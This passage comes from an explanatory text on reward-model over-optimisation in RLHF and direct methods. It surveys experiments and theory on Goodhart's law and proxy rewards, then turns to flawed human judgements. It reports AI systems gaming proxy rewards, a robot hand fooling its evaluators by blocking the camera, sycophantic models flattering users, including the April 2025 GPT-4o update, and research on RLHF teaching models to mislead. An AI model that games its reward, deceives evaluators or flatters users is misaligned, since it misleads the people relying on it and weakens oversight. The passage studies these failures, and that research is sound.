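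More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, preference models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, larger preference models generally improved faster with more data. Training for one pass over four times as many comparisons gave substantially better results, whereas making four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one. The team found a less clean relationship between α and β and the amount of data than between α and β and model size.

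Policy size had a surprisingly small effect, given that a more capable policy might be expected to find a preference model's mistakes sooner. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance as the smaller one's, with almost the same gap between preference score and gold score. This held for preference models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. These results cover only two policy sizes, so they are limited evidence of a trend.

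A newer experiment points the other way. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. They trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its verdicts. They then used DPO to train story-writing policies on fresh pairs compared by a smaller judge. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict.

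With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the gold rating of the largest policy (8 billion parameters) peaked at around step 130. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. The largest policy still reached the highest peak, and when its judge gave only verdicts, it didn't peak until step 450. Raychev and colleagues count training steps rather than KL distance, so their finding doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, but it suggests that a training schedule that suits a small policy could be too long for a larger one.

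A preference model's accuracy on held-out comparisons may not reliably predict how much optimisation it can take. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that preference models with equal loss on such comparisons are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. In the story-writing experiments, however, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than verdict-only judges did at every size, but produced policies with lower peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Among versions of the same reasoning judge, one that was 79.2 per cent accurate trained a better policy than a later one that was 82.3 per cent accurate.

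The late decline could be severe. One policy trained with a reasoning judge fell from a peak gold rating of 803 to 501 by step 460. By then it was behind a policy rated 542, whose judge was an off-the-shelf model never trained on the gold judge's verdicts.

### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model's score is the true objective by definition, even when it is silly, as when it scored the pothole higher than the sponge in the riddle above. Its judgements therefore cannot differ from the intended goal, which was also true of the simulated raters in the game experiments. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their design, because human raters' choices can differ from what people actually want, and a policy trained on their comparisons can also exploit those differences.

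The gold model may also share mistakes with the smaller models that learn from it. All the models in this experiment came from the GPT-3 family, and the researchers mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real raters. If the gold model and a smaller model both overrate long answers, a policy that writes ever longer answers will raise both scores, and the experiment will record an improvement. The measured decline could therefore be smaller than the one people would notice.

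Raychev and colleagues found something similar in one setting, where 94 per cent of the policy's stories shared the same opening line at the point where the gold judge rated it highest. Pairwise comparison is poorly suited to catching such repetition, because a judge shown two stories at a time can't see how the rest begin. Human raters would have the same difficulty. The team also had a different AI judge compare stories from policies trained by verdict-only judges with stories from policies trained by reasoning judges. It chose the verdict-only policies' stories in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

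Real raters also disagree and make errors, while the 2022 gold model always chose the response with the higher score. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human feedback with language models, found over-optimisation with human preferences and with simulated raters that varied and made random errors, but not with plain labels from GPT-4. Over-optimisation doesn't always require noise, because it also occurred with the gold model's noiseless labels. But a designer who relies on a curve measured with clean labels may overestimate how far they can optimise against a preference model trained on human labels.

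Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with human raters when they trained summarisation policies with PPO, using KL penalties of different strengths, so it is not an artefact of synthetic labels. The gold model experiments add a precise shape, which may not carry over to people. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate a preference model, which theirs could not.

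### Over-optimisation without a separate preference model

DPO and other direct methods have no separate preference model, and in their ordinary form the policy generates no new responses during training, so it might seem to have nothing to over-optimise.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the problem remains. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using three direct methods and seven values of the KL coefficient β for each method. The designer chooses this β, unlike the fitted β in the curves above. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset, and the researchers used each policy's win rate in place of the gold score.

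For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL distance increased. Policies with loose limits on KL distance did best after seeing only a quarter of the comparisons and got worse during the rest of a single pass through the data. Tests with another language model and another set of comparisons showed similar trends.

The reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β log d), fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't distinguish between these two formulas.

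Once the policy favours the preferred response, DPO can always lower its loss a little more by widening the gap between the two responses. SLiC stops widening the gap at a set margin, and IPO also penalises the policy for going past the margin. DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy at the same β and seemed less prone to over-optimisation. With the largest model, it showed little or no over-optimisation.

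Smaller models over-optimised sooner. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference policy and started to decline almost immediately. This may be compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size had only a weak effect, although the two results seem to conflict. In a direct method, one network serves as both the policy and the implied preference model, so shrinking the policy also shrinks the preference model, and smaller preference models are over-optimised sooner.

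The loss in a direct method such as DPO depends only on the responses that someone compared, so it can fail to constrain how likely the policy is to give any other response. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses, A, B and C. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the new policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives A and B 50 per cent each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1 per cent each and C the remaining 98 per cent, even if C is terrible.

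The team also trained a small network on a single comparison in a toy problem with a few dozen possible paths. All three methods made the compared paths less likely and moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the data.

A designer can't easily detect over-optimisation from the usual training statistics. With DPO and SLiC, the policy's win rate had almost no relation to how accurately its implied scores predicted people's choices. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models were better at both.

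### How many comparisons support how much optimisation?

The 2022 experiments did not establish how the amount of comparison data affects how much optimisation is worth doing. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives an answer from a simplified model of the problem.

They assume that every possible response has a true score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any prompt, each response has the same chance p of being relevant. Whoever picks the M pairs to compare does so without knowing the true scores or which responses a future prompt will make relevant. The reference policy doesn't know the true scores either. For any policy whose average KL distance from the reference policy is at most K, the average gain in true score then satisfies

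gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula takes the smaller of two limits. The first comes from the KL budget K. Aouad and colleagues show that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Since d = √K, the limit grows linearly with d, like the early part of the best-of-n curve.

The second limit comes from the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gives no better than an average score in expectation. However hard the policy is optimised, it can't do better on average than picking the best of the 2pM relevant responses by their true scores. The best of N independent draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean on average,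 which gives the logarithm in the formula.

A suitable preference model can get within a constant factor of the ceiling if the comparisons cover every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses. The factor approaches √2 or better as the budget and the number of relevant comparisons grow. The same holds when raters make random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose there are 100,000 comparisons and p is 0.01, an invented value. The second limit takes over at K = log 2,001, or 7.6, and the gain can't exceed 3.9σ. With a million comparisons, the useful budget rises to 9.9 and the maximum gain to 4.45σ, an increase of only 14 per cent. For best-of-n, the useful number of samples grows from about 5,400 to about 54,000, roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

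Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget that grows with log(pM). They argue that a smaller budget forgoes possible improvement and a larger one risks over-optimisation. A designer can use this to decide how fast the budget should grow, but not to calculate a safe budget, because p is a rough stand-in for how well comparisons carry over between prompts and nobody knows its value for a real dataset. The independence assumption is also severe. It implies that comparing two poems reveals nothing about a third, whereas a preference model is useful because it generalises to responses that nobody has compared.

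The formula also never slopes downward, so past the limit the gain can level off and stay there. The ideal preference model in the proof scores each response at its expected true score given the comparisons, so raising its score can never lower the true score on average. The theory therefore explains why further optimisation stops helping, but not why it does harm, which happens because real preference models fall short of that ideal.

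To test the formula, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained preference models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. For each preference model, they sampled up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any amount of optimisation. For the smallest preference model with error-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 per cent for a line in log M, 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M.

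These results show clearly that the benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly. They distinguish much less clearly between √(log M) and log M. The log M form fitted slightly better in two of the ten settings, both with noisy labels. The gold scores in the tests were not normally distributed, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend closely on the assumption of normality.

The recommended KL budget has only indirect support, because the fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL distance at which it occurred. The team located each peak with the gold score, which a designer would not have. They also selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy instead of training a new one. They leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

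## Why can the true objective fall while the preference score rises?

The fitted curves describe how the true objective rises and then falls during fine-tuning, but they don't explain why it falls. We can explain much of the fall by working out which policy best satisfies the KL-penalised objective.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

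where the sums run over all possible responses y. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a policy:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies match, so π\* maximizes the objective. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. DPO uses the same formula, rearranged to recover scores from probabilities.

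Reinforcement learning only approximates π\*, as did the reweighted samples in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 under the reference policy. Their preference scores are 1, 2 and 5, and their true values are 1, 2 and 0, so the third response is an exploit. The table shows how the best policy changes as β falls, weakening the penalty.

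| β | Probabilities of the three responses | KL distance | Mean preference score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0 | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.46, 0.49, 0.06 | 0.08 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 0.27, 0.48, 0.25 | 0.68 | 2.47 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.90 | 3.83 | 4.67 | 0.19 |

At first, probability moves mostly from the first response to the second, which is a real improvement. The exploit also becomes more likely, but it starts out so rare that it does little harm. The ratio of its probability to that of the second response is (0.01/0.39) × exp(3/β), so halving β squares the exponential factor. The exploit is about a ninth as likely as the second response at β = 2, half as likely at β = 1, and ten times as likely at β = 0.5.

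For tilted policies, a small cut in β raises the mean true value exactly when score and true value are positively correlated under the current policy. In this example, the correlation is 0.61 under the reference policy, reaches zero at β ≈ 2.2, where the mean true value peaks, and is −0.69 at β = 1. Each response's score stays the same, but as β falls, the policy increasingly gives responses for which a higher score means a worse answer.

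### Luck, padding and exploits

A high preference score can be misleading for several reasons, and not all of them make the true objective fall. To separate these reasons, the rows below change only the true value of the third response. The mean preference score follows the same path in every row, from 1.43 to 4.67.

| What the third response is | Its true value | Mean true value at the start | At β = 2 | At β = 1 | At β = 0.5 |
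|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very good answer that the model overrates | 3 | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.98 | 2.88 |
| The second answer with padding | 2 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.73 | 1.98 |
| Long nonsense | 0 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 0.19 |

In the first row, the preference model has made a lucky error in favour of a good response. Selecting for high scores also selects for such luck, so the policy improves by less than its score suggests. Gao and colleagues give the formula for a score that equals the true value plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. A response that scores s points above average is then, on average, better than average by

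s × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, a response scoring 4 points above average is worth 2 points more than average. The fraction is always positive, so this kind of noise makes the score overstate a response's value but can't make the true objective fall.

The second row shows a feature that merely accompanies quality. Suppose informative answers tend to be longer, and the network has learned to give one point for every 50 words. If the first two responses have 50 and 100 words, their scores are accurate. Padding the second response to 250 words raises its score from 2 to 5 without making it more informative. Wang and colleagues describe length and deferential formatting as traits that persist when training compresses many criteria into a single number. A policy can produce these traits more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

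The true objective falls only in the third row, where the 250 words are nonsense. The same rule of one point per 50 words fitted everything people had compared, but it fails badly on a response that the reference policy rarely gives and nobody has judged.

These are cases of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits Manheim and Garrabrant with separating four mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a range where the proxy and the goal are related differently. Causal Goodhart, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines it, occurs when the link between the proxy and the goal is not causal, so changing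 the proxy may not affect the goal. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone deliberately games the proxy.

Gao and colleagues expect extremal failures to be the main cause of the fall in their experiments. The nonsense response is one such failure, and it can occur without any intent by the policy because reweighting alone brings it to 90 per cent.

### Can any proxy be completely safe?

The strictest form of safety would be a proxy on which no improvement could ever lower the true objective. For two rewards to be hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, there must be two available policies, π and π′, with

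J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average results under the two rewards.

The three-response example shows why nearly every pair is hackable once policies may act at random. Each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are the policies that always give the same response. A policy's mean score is a weighted sum of its probabilities, so policies with equal mean scores lie on parallel lines, one for each score. Policies with equal mean true value also lie on parallel lines. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, some change to any policy inside the triangle raises one mean and lowers the other. For agents that take many steps, Skalse and colleagues apply the same reasoning to how often a policy takes each action in each situation.

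Excluding poor policies doesn't help, because the lines still cross in whatever part of the triangle remains. The result therefore also covers the set of policies within some fixed margin of the best possible proxy reward, and the set of nearly deterministic policies.

A proxy that never reverses the true order of a finite list of policies can still do so once policies may choose responses at random. Suppose three responses have true values 0, 1 and 2 and proxy scores 0, 0 and 1. The proxy never reverses the true order of policies that always give the same response. But a policy that gives the third response 45 per cent of the time and the first otherwise has a mean true value of 0.9 and a mean score of 0.45. A policy that always gives the second response has a higher true value, 1, but a lower score, 0. Language models choose their words at random, so such reversals can occur with them.

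The theorem is general because its definition of unhackability is very strict. Two rewards count as hackable even if training would never reach any of the policies they rank in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change, however badly its proxy would score one. Their result rules out a general guarantee, but it gives no estimate of how likely or severe a fall in the true objective would be.

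### What happens to qualities the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows how limited resources can make the true objective fall. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but they can't all be improved at once. The robot's proxy includes only some of these attributes. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because any resources used on it could have improved an attribute in the proxy.

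Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose, with invented values, that the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and that no amount can go below zero. The proxy is then 2, and the true total, which counts all four, is 16. Moving to 5 units of everything raises the proxy to 10 and the total to 20. Continuing until diversity and well-being reach zero raises the proxy to 14.1, but the total falls to 14.1, below where it started.

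The early trades are good because the system has plenty of diversity and little revenue. Later, each extra unit of revenue requires giving up other attributes that are worth more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any fixed proxy that omits something, the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

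If the robot can keep the omitted attributes exactly as they were, a suitable proxy avoids this failure, because every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. A policy that writes responses has no obvious way to keep those attributes fixed. If its preference model gives no weight to whether citations are real, the policy can sacrifice accuracy for fluency without lowering its score. How well the theorem describes an actual preference model depends on whether the model gives a quality no weight or just too little.

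### Why accuracy on the comparisons is not enough

Fluri and others proved in 2024 that a policy trained on a learned reward can fall far short of the best available policy (high regret) even when the reward has low training error. This can happen because training error is an average over the data, while optimisation pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, however rare they are in the data.

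Suppose the exploit in the three-response example has a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons drawn from the reference policy contains 200,000 responses, and the chance that none of them is the exploit is about 82 per cent. The preference model can then predict every comparison as well as the raters' consistency allows, and tests on similar data are unlikely to reveal the problem.

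Rarity gives little protection against optimisation. If the exploit is a one-in-a-hundred response, it overtakes the second response when β falls to 0.82, and if it is one in a million, when β falls to 0.23. The exploit is ten thousand times rarer in the second case, but the penalty only has to be about three and a half times weaker, because the tilt grows exponentially as β falls.

Reducing the average error still helps, because it limits how large the mistakes on common responses can be. But with any average error above zero, a response can be rare enough to keep the average that low and overrated enough that a policy trained with a weak penalty mostly produces it.

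### When a small KL distance allows a huge score

So far, a strong enough penalty would have kept the exploit rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) identify a case in *Catastrophic Goodhart* where that protection fails. They write the score as the true value plus an error and ask how quickly the probability of a large error falls with its size under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t.

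They prove that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean score and an arbitrarily small KL distance from the reference policy. The policy in the proof behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, but gives responses that score above some very high threshold t a little more often.

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy. With t at 1,000, the reference policy exceeds the threshold once in a billion responses. Raising that to once in a hundred adds at least about 10 points to the mean score, with a KL distance of about 0.15. With t at a million, a policy needs to exceed the threshold only once in 100,000 responses for the same gain. The KL distance is then about 0.0003, and it keeps falling as t rises.

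If the chance were instead e^(−t), a light tail, the same procedure would require a KL distance of about 10 at either threshold. Such high scores are so improbable under the reference policy that making them even slightly common requires multiplying their probability by an enormous factor.

The tilting formula fails in the heavy-tailed case because its total, Z, which is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is infinite. No best policy exists, and the penalised objective keeps rising as the policy moves to more extreme scores. If the errors cause the heavy tail and true values are light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference policy can't have a much higher mean true value than the reference policy, however high its score.

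Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although in the case they prove, the policy is no better than the reference policy but not necessarily worse. They also say training may not find these policies. When β is fixed, they think the score and KL distance are more likely to both grow, which may improve the true value. They are more worried about systems that cap the KL distance or adjust β to keep that distance near a target. Once the mean score is large, the easiest way to raise it further within the cap may be to make rare exploits more extreme and let the quality of ordinary outputs fall.

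The same danger appears when someone simply keeps the highest-scoring outputs. In the basic model of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of the true value. Score and true value are therefore negatively correlated among the highest-scoring outputs.

### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the mean true value without limit. The tilt exp((true value + error)/β) is the product of two factors, one that reweights the true values and one that reweights the errors. Because the errors are independent of true value, reweighting them doesn't change the distribution of true values. As long as the averages involved are finite, the policy therefore has the same distribution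 of true values as if it had been trained on the true objective at the same β, and the errors only inflate its score.

Selecting for extremely high scores can achieve very little even when the score's errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution. Outputs with true values between −1 and 1 receive normally distributed errors with variance 4, and all others receive none. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from the first group, so the average true value of the top scorers can't exceed 1 in the limit. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it should be 1 because selection favours values near the top of the range.

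Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption for the case where true value and error are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. Among outputs that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If the true value varies more than the error, a + c is always positive and the true value keeps rising with the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, although the correlation between the true value and the score still shrinks towards zero among the top scorers.

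If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and selecting for a high score lowers the true objective from the start. If the score and the true objective are jointly normal, the slope never changes sign, so the true objective can't rise and then fall as selection gets stronger. That pattern requires the score to relate to the true objective differently in extreme responses than in ordinary ones.

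Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example has that property. The true value is never negative and has a mean of 1, while the error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest where the true value is smallest. With one choice of settings, the average true value among outputs scoring above m is roughly 1/m², or 0.01 when m is 10. A lighter power-law tail makes the true value fall faster in this example, because a very large error is then stronger evidence of a very low true value. We therefore can't tell from the thickness of the tail alone whether the true value will fall. We also need to know which responses the errors favour.

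### A guarantee for correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, look for a guarantee that doesn't assume independence. They consider a proxy reward reasonable if its correlation r with the true reward is positive under a base policy, such as the reference policy in fine-tuning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward. In the three-response example, the policy at β = 1 counts as reward hacking and the one at β = 2 does not.

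They prove that

true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [score gain/σ_score − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π/π_ref under the new policy, minus 1. The new policy must also never do anything that the base policy never does.

The bound holds because the score is the sum of a part that follows the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it under the base policy. The square-root term limits how much a policy at a given χ² can gain from the remainder. Any further gain in score must come from the true reward.

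In the example, r is 0.61. At β = 2, χ² is 0.27 and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.045; the actual gain is 0.052. At β = 1, χ² rises to 5.8 and the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.16; the actual loss is 0.15.

Chi-squared divergence gives this protection because it penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses much more heavily than KL distance does. In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of a million, the KL distance is about 0.0003, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

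The guarantee is hard to use in practice because a designer needs to know how well the proxy correlates with the true reward, which nobody can measure. The bound may also never rise above zero, in which case it doesn't guarantee any improvement. For agents that take many actions, χ² has to compare the situations the policies reach, as it does in the penalty that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's action probabilities but drives the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a similar guarantee in general.

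### Which conditions hold in real preference models?

Kwa and colleagues checked for heavy tails in the scores of two open preference models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama text. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

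Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the team also searched for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so unlikely under the Llama model that producing it 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL distance of 13.35, and would have raised the mean score by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart would require a very high score at a very small KL distance.

This is fairly good evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but it doesn't settle the question for other models. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. The tests also measured the distribution of scores, not errors, because errors can't be computed without the true objective. Kwa and colleagues think it unlikely that the scores would be light-tailed if the errors were heavy-tailed.

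A preference model's errors are probably not independent of true value. If they were independent and light-tailed, the true objective should not fall, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because responses with large errors also tend to be bad, though they allow that OpenAI's preference models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. Either way, they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect preference models has worked as well as it has.

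Laidlaw and colleagues checked the correlation condition in a language-model experiment that used a larger preference model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The two models' scores were correlated on the base policy's responses. When the team optimised the smaller model's score without a penalty, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best penalty strength for each method, the true reward reached 16.81 under a KL penalty and 16.94 under a chi-squared penalty. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so the experiment supports staying close to the base policy more clearly than it supports either penalty over the other. The team did not train a policy on the larger model for comparison because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

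## What if the human judgements are themselves mistaken?

In an early experiment with human comparisons, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives this as an example of a policy that tricks its evaluators.

A preference model that predicted these raters perfectly would still have rewarded the wrong thing, because their judgements differed from what was intended. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only have repeated the error. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to check people's judgements against something else, such as a known answer.

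### Do raters reward agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy, by which they mean seeking human approval in unwanted ways, in all five assistants they tested. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

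To see whether raters had encouraged this, the team analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a simple statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthful responses.

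Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This comparison favoured the sycophantic response, because it was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, though the sycophantic response still won 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

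Crowd workers showed a similar pattern. They usually chose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They had read a convincing argument for something false and could not look anything up.

Optimising against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling reduced two of the three kinds the team measured, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so preference training can't be its only source. In a harsher test, the team told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used the preference model to pick the best one. About 75 per cent of the picks were sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always preferred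 the truth, the figure was about 25 per cent, so truthful responses were often available when the preference model picked sycophantic ones.

Those models date from 2023, and some agreement is proper, since a user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates warranted agreement from agreement with a claim that needs correcting. Its AI grader scored how strongly each response in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92 per cent of 299 test items. The gap in the table, in percentage points, is how often people preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

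| Dataset | Who compared the responses | Gap overall | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this undermines the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. The last column shows that the preference depends heavily on who compares the responses and what instructions they receive. Chatbot Arena's users favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by a wide margin, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured resistance.

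Training can turn a weak preference in the data into a strong one in the policy. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable response in about 59 per cent of the pairs that differed in agreeableness, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score difference of 0.35. Suppose a preference model learned this as a fixed bonus for agreement, and two responses were otherwise equal in score and equally likely under the reference policy. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight β would then be e^(0.35/β) times as likely to give the agreeable response as the other one. That ratio is about 2 when β is 0.5 and more than 1,000 when β is 0.05.

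It is uncertain whether real preference models learn such a uniform bonus, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any on these datasets. They warn that when a dataset contains many valid claims, agreement could be rewarded for good reasons and a model could still learn a broader association between agreement and reward. They also found a source of sycophancy unrelated to raters. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points.

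### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to replies. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with the update's other changes, weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who gives a thumbs-up to advice to quit their job may feel differently about it a month later, and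 the rating doesn't capture that.

The case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed, though each had looked beneficial by itself.

Before the release, the usual automated evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But the A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had just been added to the model's reward, so the test partly checked the model against the same kind of feedback it was trained on. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

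Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

### When training makes mistakes harder to catch

People can at least spot flattery if they look for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on human approval (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) could also make wrong answers look right. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem.

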